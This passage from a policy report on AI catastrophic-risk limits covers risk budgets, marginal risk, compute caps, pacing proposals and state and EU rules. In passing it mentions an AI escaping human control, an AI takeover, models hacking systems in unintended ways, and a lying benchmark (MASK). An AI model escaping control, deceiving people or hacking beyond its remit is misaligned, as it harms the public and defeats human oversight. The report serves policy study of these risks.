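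The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It argues that publishing them lets specialists see exactly where they disagree and correct one another, which is harder when the conclusion is only that a risk is "low". The ransomware exercise supports this, because it traced most of the disagreement to the quantities. Police records, insurance claims and surveys of victims could narrow the range of estimates for some of them.

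Cyberattacks are also among the easier AI risks to model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews this work and other recent models, including one that estimates how far AI cuts the cost of the hardest steps in an attack. The paper describes the field as immature compared with risk modelling in other dangerous industries. The field has no settled way to combine model test results, usage data, incident reports and trials with human participants into one estimate. Some harms, such as discrimination, may be hard to quantify.

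### The dispute over using a number

Supporters of risk thresholds argue that setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A developer that has published a limit of $100 million in extra damage can't easily call an estimate of $120 million tolerable.

Current frameworks do little to prevent such reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer promised in its framework to bring risks to an "acceptable" level and to avoid "severe harm", but defined neither term. The evaluation acknowledged that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, but noted that the developer will use some tolerance anyway and could state it.

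However, a fixed limit gives the company a reason to bias the estimate instead. The developer with the $120 million estimate can pass by deciding that attackers will use its model in 10% of attempts rather than 30%. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest having regulators check the estimates, or having different assessors estimate each step. In the ransomware example, one panel could estimate the share of attempts and another the added chance of success, without knowing which answers would let the model pass. The experts in the survey agreed more strongly that companies would play down risks (1.44) than that reliable methods were lacking (1.23).

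The industry accepts risk thresholds in principle but considers them premature. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that risk thresholds "provide the most direct link between risk and societal impact". The forum considers them hard to apply for now because there is little historical data on AI, which may fail in unprecedented ways and interacts with society in ways that are difficult to model. It regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise. Any limit would bind the forum's members, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Koessler and colleagues, who support risk thresholds, give much the same reasons for caution.

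The lack of historical data is a much bigger problem for rare harms than for frequent ones. If ransomware attacks succeed hundreds of times a year, a few years of records will show whether an estimate was badly wrong. An engineered pandemic may happen once or never. Suppose the limit is one such pandemic in 10,000 years and the true risk is a hundred times higher, at one in 100 years. The chance of a decade without one is still about 90%, so an assessor could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the developers were within the limit.

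Researchers then have to rely on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this partly by noting that the American nuclear regulator uses expert judgement successfully. The comparison is limited because analysts can test a reactor's generators but not how many people would attempt a biological attack if an AI model made it easier. Ziosi and colleagues also warn of the false precision that critics see in aviation's one-in-a-billion limits.

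A safety margin is one way to deal with this. In the ransomware example, the highest result in the table is nine times the central estimate and the lowest is about a tenth of it. If other models had the same spread, a developer with a central estimate below about $11 million would pass the $100 million limit under every combination of assumptions in the table, and one with a central estimate above about $1.1 billion would always fail. In the wide range between those figures, the result would depend on which assumptions the assessor believes. So even poor estimates can identify some developers whose safeguards are clearly insufficient, and some whose safeguards are clearly sufficient for the risks in the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks often have no safety margin, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for one.

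Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) put less weight on probabilities. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, they argue for "intolerable risk thresholds", measurable points at which particular dangerous scenarios become possible. They want these thresholds to have wide safety margins, and developers to be prepared to cancel a release if a model approaches a threshold. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley, has recommended specific thresholds in eight areas, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and discrimination.

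Assessors could apply such thresholds sooner, because they would not have to estimate how often people will attempt an attack. But if the thresholds don't account for likelihood, they share the main drawback of today's capability thresholds, since an attack can be possible but very unlikely.

### Who should set the limit

People have to choose the risk threshold, just as they have to choose the temperature limit behind a carbon budget. Engineers have no special authority on whether society should accept another $100 million of damage for a model's benefits.

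Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set the limit, because the harm falls largely on people outside the company, which gives the company weaker reasons to consider it. They would still prefer a limit set by the company to none. Newman and colleagues want government, academia and civil society to help choose the thresholds as well as check whether models have crossed them. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of safety. They also doubt that industry bodies funded almost entirely by the leading developers can count as independent.

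The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* most firmly rejected the statement that companies alone should decide on thresholds, but they did not want governments to decide alone either. The question covered all kinds of threshold, not just limits on risk.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
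| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The respondents wanted advice from researchers (1.43) more than from the public (0.66), and some worried that people without technical knowledge could contribute little. The survey did not separate estimating the chance that an attack succeeds from deciding how much risk is tolerable. The worry is reasonable for the first task but weaker for the second, since members of the public would bear much of the risk.

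A panel would also help with the estimates, because neither developers nor governments can complete them alone. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in national defences.

Koessler and colleagues list three main ways to set a risk threshold. One is to look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. The experts in the survey were neutral about this (−0.02), perhaps because drivers choose the risk and benefit from it, while victims of a cyberattack do neither.

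The second option is to copy another industry's threshold. Many regulators do so, and many have settled on a yearly risk of death of one in a million for any one person. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a developer could find a precedent for almost any figure in that range.

The third approach is to weigh benefits against harms. Shipping regulators have done this by calculating how much benefit aviation produces for each death and allowing ships the same ratio. Aviation has good statistics and an excellent safety record. The regulators measure benefit by revenue, so a similar rule for AI would let a developer cause more harm as its sales grew. It would also give little credit for a scientific discovery that helped everyone but earned the developer nothing.

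This debate lacks evidence about what the public would accept. A public consultation alongside the expert survey drew 45 people, who discussed how to set thresholds and who should be involved. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Neither the consultation nor the survey asked anyone how many deaths or how much damage would be too much.

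## Dividing a societal risk budget among AI developers

A limit on each model does not limit the total risk. If 24 models each add $100 million a year to ransomware damage, each passes the test in the earlier example, but together they cost society an extra $2.4 billion a year. Climate policy starts from the total instead. The AI equivalent would be a risk budget, in which a government decides how much risk society will accept from all advanced AI together, then divides it among the developers.

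### A budget of 1 in 10,000 a year

Suppose a government allows the most capable AI models to create a combined 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills at least a million people. This figure is an illustration, and public debate might lead to one a hundred times higher or lower. Six developers share the risk budget equally, and each releases four major models a year.

| Level | Permitted chance of catastrophe |
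|---|---|
| All developers, per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each developer, per year | 1 in 60,000 |
| Each release | 1 in 240,000, or about 4 in a million |

Aviation divides its total risk budget among failure conditions in this way. Nobody could build the AI budget by adding up the risks developers already accept, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of them stated a risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity.

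The shares are too small for experience to confirm. If each release carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, the chance that *n* releases pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 240,000, an assessor needs to see so many releases without a catastrophe that the chance of this happening would be only 5% if *p* were 1 in 240,000. That requires about 3 ÷ *p* releases, or 720,000. At 24 releases a year, this would take 30,000 years.

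After ten years and 240 releases without a catastrophe, an assessor could be 95% confident only that the risk per release was below about 1 in 80, which is 3,000 times the permitted share.

A developer would therefore have to rely on risk models and argument to make its case. In the ransomware example, varying the assumptions within a plausible range changed the result roughly tenfold in either direction. If the uncertainty were as wide here, a developer would need a central estimate of about 4 in 10 million to be reasonably sure of staying within 4 in a million.

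### Why risk does not add up like carbon

One tonne of CO2 warms the climate as much as any other, so regulators can let one company emit more if another emits less. Risks are much harder to exchange. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing 100 both come to 100 expected deaths, but few governments would treat them as equal. There is no agreed way to weigh human extinction against other harms. A government would probably need a separate budget for each level of severity, as the FAA has for aircraft failures.

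Adding the developers' shares gives almost exactly the chance of at least one catastrophe when the probabilities are tiny and the releases don't affect one another. But developers train similar systems by similar methods, so their models may share a flaw. In the extreme case, where all six developers' models always fail together, the chance of at least one catastrophe is a single developer's share, 1 in 60,000 a year, but six catastrophes would happen at once.

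Correlation increases risk more when it is between a developer's own safeguards. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million, well within the share for one release. But if they have a common weakness, like the generators with a shared fuel tank, and some trick defeats both 1 time in 10,000, the risk rises to about 101 in a million, or 24 times the share.

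Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. An attacker might plan with one model and write code with another, even if neither model would be enough alone. The risk could then be within the limit in each of six separate assessments while the combined risk exceeded the budget.

Each model's share of the budget shrinks when new developers enter and when old models stay in use. A seventh developer with four releases a year would cut the allowance per release from 4.2 to 3.6 in a million, and the other six would have to strengthen safeguards they had already shown to be sufficient. Even with six developers, if each model stays in use for three years, 72 models share the yearly budget and each gets 1.4 in a million. Newcomers complicate carbon budgets too, but a cleaner steelmaker at least reduces a dirtier one's emissions by taking its sales. A new AI developer may win customers from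 its rivals without making their models less available to an attacker.

Nobody can directly measure how much of its risk budget a developer has used. An assessor can tell from a steelmaker's fuel bills that it has exceeded its carbon allowance, but a developer that creates ten times its permitted risk will almost certainly still get through the year without a catastrophe. The assessor could look for warning signs, such as safeguards that failed without causing harm, but would still need a risk model to estimate a probability from them.

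Finally, a carbon budget is a fixed total, while this risk budget renews every year. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year adds up to nearly 1% over a century. For a harm that ends civilisation, the government would have to choose a total for all time and spread it over the years. If the world overshoots its carbon budget, it may be able to remove some of the CO2 later, at great cost, but the worst AI catastrophe may leave nobody to repair the damage.

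### Marginal risk

Developers often avoid addressing the total risk by looking only at marginal risk, which depends on the baseline they choose. In the ransomware example, the baseline was a world without the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a more contested baseline, the risk from competitors' models. As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

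To see the difficulty in an extreme case, suppose three developers are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Each independently has an 80% chance of succeeding. The first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe, and that system decides everyone's fate.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
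|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Any of the three developers can truthfully say that if it withdrew, the risk would fall by only 2.9 percentage points. All three would pass a rule that let each developer add at most 5 points, yet the chance of disaster would be 89.3%. Their marginal risks total 8.6 points, so about 81 points are not attributed to any developer.

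The Shapley value, a method from game theory, closes that gap. Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, a page on a website about managing AI risk, mentions it among the methods for making shares add up to the total. Each developer's share is its average contribution to the risk over every order in which the three could have entered the race. Here that is (72 + 14.4 + 2.9) ÷ 3, or 29.8 points each, so all three would fail the 5-point test. But an assessor has to estimate the whole risk before dividing it this way, and marginal risk is attractive largely because it avoids that estimate.

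Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It measures the difference a model makes, and it is easier to estimate than absolute risk because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. If attackers already have an equally capable model without safeguards, a second developer's costly safeguards may protect few people.

The measure can also count in favour of a careful newcomer. Suppose the third developer has a 50% chance of making its system safe, and all three are equally likely to be first. Its entry then lowers the chance of disaster from 86.4% to 76.1%, so its marginal risk is about minus 10 percentage points. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by building AI carefully and setting an example, Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist.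 If he is right, that is a good reason for Anthropic to take part. But a 76.1% chance of disaster is still far above any tolerable total, so a developer can lower the overall risk and still leave it unacceptably high.

OpenAI's framework sets conditions meant to limit this reasoning. The company may relax its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

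Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably, since they struggle to measure even their own models' abilities and safeguards. A rival's unprotected model makes a developer's safeguards redundant only if attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Other kinds of risk grow with each new model or user. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second could double the chance that one escapes. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of people exposed.

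Small increases in risk can also accumulate unnoticed. If six developers each relax their safeguards once a quarter, and each change raises the total risk by 2%, the total is 61% higher after a year, even though every developer could call each of its own changes small. Williams and colleagues point out that an aircraft manufacturer or airline would hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

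### The few written proposals

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from SaferAI, defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. This is the amount that a risk budget would divide among developers. The paper argues that regulators should set it through a democratic process, and proposes that each developer state its own tolerance until they do.

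Those two ideas conflict unless someone divides the total risk among developers. The paper gives the example of tolerating at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If six developers each adopted 10% as their own limit and used all of it, the yearly chance of at least one such attack would be 47%, assuming independence. To keep the total at 10%, each developer's limit could be only about 1.7%.

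The closest proposal to a full risk budget is the Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, which is a web page, not a peer-reviewed paper. Under this proposal, policymakers would choose an acceptable total risk, then divide it among sectors, organisations and finally individual AI systems. Developers with unused risk allowances could sell permits to others, and the total would shrink as safety methods improved.

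The page's allocation rules come from climate policy and raise the same disputes. Under grandfathering, a company that has deployed 20% of the world's AI computing power would get 20% of the budget, which favours incumbents. Equal shares for every AI system would give a spelling checker as much as a model that can design viruses. Another rule on the page would give developers with advanced safety teams less, because they can do more checks. This mirrors a climate rule that gives rich countries smaller carbon budgets, but it would leave the least experienced developers with the largest allowances.

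Its list of unsolved problems includes how to measure risk and who is responsible for it. If a hospital adapts a developer's model and a doctor misuses it, any of the three might have to pay for the permit. Trading would make measurement errors worse. Suppose a developer sells a permit for a risk of 4 in a million that it thinks it doesn't need, but its estimate of its own risk is ten times too low. The buyer then creates the extra risk while the seller still creates the risk it failed to count.

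Some researchers use the term "risk budget" for a smaller problem. *CENTRY* (2026), a November preprint, divides the permitted risk of a single AI system among its data, hardware and models. An engineer could use this division to decide where to add protection, but someone must already have set the system's risk limit.

Other proposals would divide the losses from a disaster rather than the risk of one. An article in Lawfare proposes making the leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not afford to pay for, which would give them a financial reason to monitor one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. Prices in such a market might one day provide independent estimates of risk. Neither scheme sets a limit on risk, and no payment can compensate for the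 worst outcomes.

### Training compute as a countable substitute

If nobody can measure risk, governments could ration something that causes it. The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments could add up operations across developers, and auditors could check each developer's count against the number of chips it used and the hours they ran.

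The European Union already uses this measure. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. Developers of models above this threshold have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but the Act does not limit how many operations they may use.

*Taking control* (2023) proposed that a multinational institution enforce a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time. Developers of systems above some lower threshold would have to provide positive evidence of safety.

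This cap applies to each model, so it does not limit the total. Twenty-four models at 10²⁴ operations use 2.4 × 10²⁵ together, and a seventh developer would raise that to 2.8 × 10²⁵. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, lists a maximum number of chips per organisation among its options. That would limit each organisation's total capacity, but the combined capacity of all organisations would still grow with each new one.

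*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a shared total for computing operations, with tradable allowances. However, the total covers only the operations used to run models for consumers, and the scheme is meant to make AI more efficient. The paper rejects a blanket cap, which would also cover development, as harsh and unrealistic.

Even a shared total of training compute would be a poor measure of danger. With 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train one very capable model or 100 small ones, and the risk could differ enormously. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming 1,000 Gt of CO2 causes, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the catastrophic risk from 10²⁶ operations. The total also leaves out abilities a model gains from better tools or from more time to work on each answer.

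Training a model to a given ability also takes fewer operations as researchers find better methods. If methods become six times as efficient each year, then after two years a model trained at a fixed compute cap would match one that needed 36 times as many operations under the old methods.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Some later estimates of the rate are higher. The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed cap.

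| Rate of improvement | Gain per year | Effective compute at the cap after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 47 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 27 months |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 17 months |
| Sixfold a year | 6 times | 36 times | 15 months |

A regulator could tighten the cap to compensate. At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ within two years. But if the regulator assumed sixfold progress and the true figure was 2.8, the cap would end up at less than a quarter of the right level. Scientists also revise the carbon budget, but the warming from a tonne of CO2 does not multiply every year.

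A compute cap could still slow development, since the largest training runs need thousands of chips that are hard to hide. But it is a weak test of sufficiency, because an assessor could verify that a developer had stayed under the cap without learning how much risk its models created.

### Whether pacing proposals define something to share

In 2026 many people in the industry began to call for "pacing", which means controlling how fast the most capable AI advances. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools it described as missing. It proposed no limit. Four months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still thought that no one knew what pacing meant or how to do it.

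Some proposals would limit AI capability directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would have a qualified agency block models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he did not specify the first limit. Developers could all obey a capability ceiling, but they could not divide it among themselves, because two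 models at half the permitted capability do not add up to one at the limit.

Amodei does give a figure for time, proposing that developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. Each developer would serve the full wait, so there is again nothing to divide among developers.

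*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) comes closest to proposing a common limit that can be measured. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In the proposal's example, capabilities research and development falls from 64% to 19% of a company's computing power.

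Auditors could count this in chip-hours, after converting different chips to a common unit. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, since some research improves both safety and capabilities.

The 15% cap is a share of each company's own compute, so it works like grandfathering. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities work, and one with 100,000 chips could use 15,000. If the larger company tripled its chips, its allowance would rise to 450,000. A government could instead fix the total number of chip-hours and divide it among companies, but it would need to keep lowering the total as methods improved.

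Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A company could therefore comply with the cap, and have an auditor confirm it, without doing what the cap's designers consider enough.

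## Judging an AI safety policy today without an agreed benchmark

No government has published a limit on the risk that AI developers may create, so an assessor must rely on laws that mostly test whether developers meet their own targets, scores that compare companies with one another, and whatever evidence each developer releases.

### What the current rules test

The European Union comes closest to requiring a limit. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code, but developers can choose whether to sign it. Under its fourth commitment (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), signatories specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to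 decide whether to go on developing, selling or using a model.

The developer chooses the criteria, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer must make them measurable and fix them in advance so that it can't loosen them when a release is due. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, adds that signatories must justify their approach and leave a safety margin.

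Suppose one developer requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 10% of simulated attacks on a company network, and another waits until it succeeds in 90%. Both criteria are measurable and fixed in advance, but the second developer would have more trouble justifying its choice. The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. European regulators can therefore, in effect, reject an inadequate policy, but they have no published figure to judge it by.

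Illinois has the strictest check on whether developers meet their own targets. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028, and many of the law's other duties are borrowed from California and New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state's House voted 110 to 0 for the bill (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

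Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a framework, describe how they define their capability thresholds, and follow the framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

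But the Act gives nobody the power to reject a framework because its thresholds are too high. This gives a company that fears a penalty a reason to promise less, since the developer with the 10% threshold may have to pay $1 million if it adds its safeguards late, while the developer with the 90% threshold passes its audit.

The legislature did set two terms that developers can't change. It defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It didn't specify how probable such an incident must be, and the Act covers any risk that is "foreseeable and material". The Act also restricts the baseline for marginal risk. A developer may disregard dangerous information that people can already find in much the same form in a source such as a textbook, but not if the source is another general-purpose AI model.

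As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would set its own standards and could withdraw certification from a model that fell short, so someone other than the developer could reject an inadequate policy. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits, but they might look for the most lenient body. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but would not set the standard they audit against.

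On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what his administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended".

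One clause goes further by committing the companies to a result rather than a procedure. They promise that none of their models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so an outsider can tell when a company has broken the promise.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the freedom to choose an auditor and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish broken promises. Cato, a libertarian think tank, also expects audits to assure the public that companies meet the highest standards of care. That claims too much, because an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as planned even when those controls are weak.

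The US government has in practice rejected models, but without a public standard to judge them by. According to Fortune (2026), in June 2026 it used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. The administration later declined to publish its framework for reviewing new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers can do little to challenge a decision, because the assessments are classified and the executive order behind the reviews gives no standard for deciding which models it covers.

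| Rule | Whose criterion decides what is acceptable | Who can reject a policy as too weak |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer's, fixed in advance and justified | The European Commission, through its powers under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's, for harms that the Act defines | Nobody |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | The certifying body's | The certifying body |
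| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | None, since it regulates auditors | Nobody |
| White House accord | The developer's, apart from the promise on hacking | Nobody outside the company |
| US government model reviews | The government's, unpublished | In practice, the government |

Governments may still agree on a common standard. In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a "Paris call" that commits them to developing and following common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

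### What outside scores measure

Researchers have started to grade the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper from the non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria might include whether a company commits to an outside audit or defines the most risk it will accept. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it could hardly do better. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

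The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The last column of the table combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. (In places the paper gives 51% instead of 54% for the combined best practices. That figure results from using 28%, OpenAI's score for analysing risks, where the combined 39% belongs.)

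A company could reach 54% by copying promises its competitors have already made, so it would struggle to argue that those promises are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which is an old and well-understood practice.

The scores for setting a risk tolerance were among the lowest. All 12 companies scored below 25%, and only three scored above 10%.

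| Developer | What its framework specifies | Score for setting a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined | Below 10% |

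Even the top three don't say how likely the outcome is allowed to be, and they set different thresholds for harm. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. One that killed 60 would fall below both, though it would count as a catastrophe in Illinois. Almost none of the companies had sought outside advice on what to tolerate, and none described how it had chosen its threshold.

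A high score would not show that a framework is sufficient. The researchers checked whether each framework contained a given kind of promise, not whether the promise was strict enough. Their example is a company that defines its capability thresholds clearly but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The two developers with thresholds of 10% and 90% could get the same score.

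Comparison with peers is also a problem because the best available practice depends on what companies promise. If the leaders weakened their frameworks, the combined best score would fall and the other companies would appear to have caught up. The researchers found frameworks that had been weakened without clear justification. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and the company's Grok 4 model then exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after Grok 4, had no such thresholds. Someone who read only that version would see no missed target, as happens when a company rewrites its emissions target before the deadline.

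Scorers can also have interests of their own. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the criteria come from a method SaferAI proposed. The team published its reasons for every score, which lets readers check for bias.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more topics in less detail. According to the SaferAI study, it used 33 indicators in six areas. It counts safety research and published test results as well as written promises, which can reverse a ranking. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer language, while the index placed Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI's ranking is more useful for judging what a company has promised, and the index is more useful for judging what it does. Both rankings could be correct even if both companies' safeguards were insufficient.

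The institute's material also shows that a numerical limit is not enough. In 2025 xAI set two limits for its model. It should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in less than half the cases in a test called MASK. The institute objected that neither figure was tied to a particular threat or safeguard. If each rewording of a question gave an attacker an independent 1 in 20 chance of an answer, 14 attempts would give him about an even chance of getting one, so a model could meet the limit and still answer a persistent attacker.

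### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor can still reach a verdict in some cases without an agreed benchmark, provided they state the standard they used. A climate validator does this when approving a target based on a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C. The steps below are a proposal based on the methods already described, and no official body has adopted them.

1. *Find the stated tolerance.* Look for the worst outcome the developer will accept, and how likely it may be. If the framework gives only one of the two, record the other as missing.

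2. *Reconstruct the implied tolerance.* A developer that releases a model accepts whatever risk remains, even if it never states a figure. Estimate that risk from the number of likely attackers, the share that the safeguards would miss, and the chance that the model's help leads to disaster.

3. *Check the baseline.* Find out whether the developer counts the whole risk or only what it adds to a world in which competitors' models already exist.

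4. *Compare with peers and with other industries.* Peers show which protections are feasible. Other industries show how much risk society has accepted elsewhere.

5. *Test the evidence for the safeguards.* Ask who ran the tests, whether they tried to defeat the safeguards, and whether one failure could defeat several protections at once.

6. *Give a verdict.* A policy is sufficient by a named standard if the risk stays within it even under pessimistic assumptions. It is insufficient if the risk exceeds the standard even under optimistic ones. If the answer depends on which plausible assumptions the assessor picks, report that it cannot be determined.

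Suppose a developer defines severe harm as an attack that kills 1,000 people. An assessor estimates that 200 capable attackers a year would try to use its model for such an attack, that the safeguards would miss 1 in 1,000 of them, and that 1 in 20 of those missed would succeed. The implied tolerance is then 200 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.01 attacks a year, or one every 100 years.

The assessor compares this risk with the British criterion that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should not be expected more than once in 5,000 years. The developer accepts an attack that would kill 20 times as many people and happen 50 times as often, so the safeguards are insufficient by that standard. Even if the estimated frequency is ten times too high, the attack would happen once in 1,000 years, which is still five times as often as the criterion allows.

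Showing that a policy is sufficient is much harder. To leave a tenfold margin for error, the central estimate would have to be one attack in 50,000 years. With the other figures unchanged, the safeguards could miss only 1 attacker in 500,000. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, the developer would need about 1.5 million realistic attempts with no successes. An assessor using this procedure will therefore find some policies insufficient and leave many undetermined, but can rarely call one sufficient.

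The developer could object that its model serves people all over the world and brings much larger benefits than the single industrial site covered by the British criterion. That is a fair argument for a looser standard, but the developer would still have to say how much looser, and so publish the figure that its framework left out.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber level

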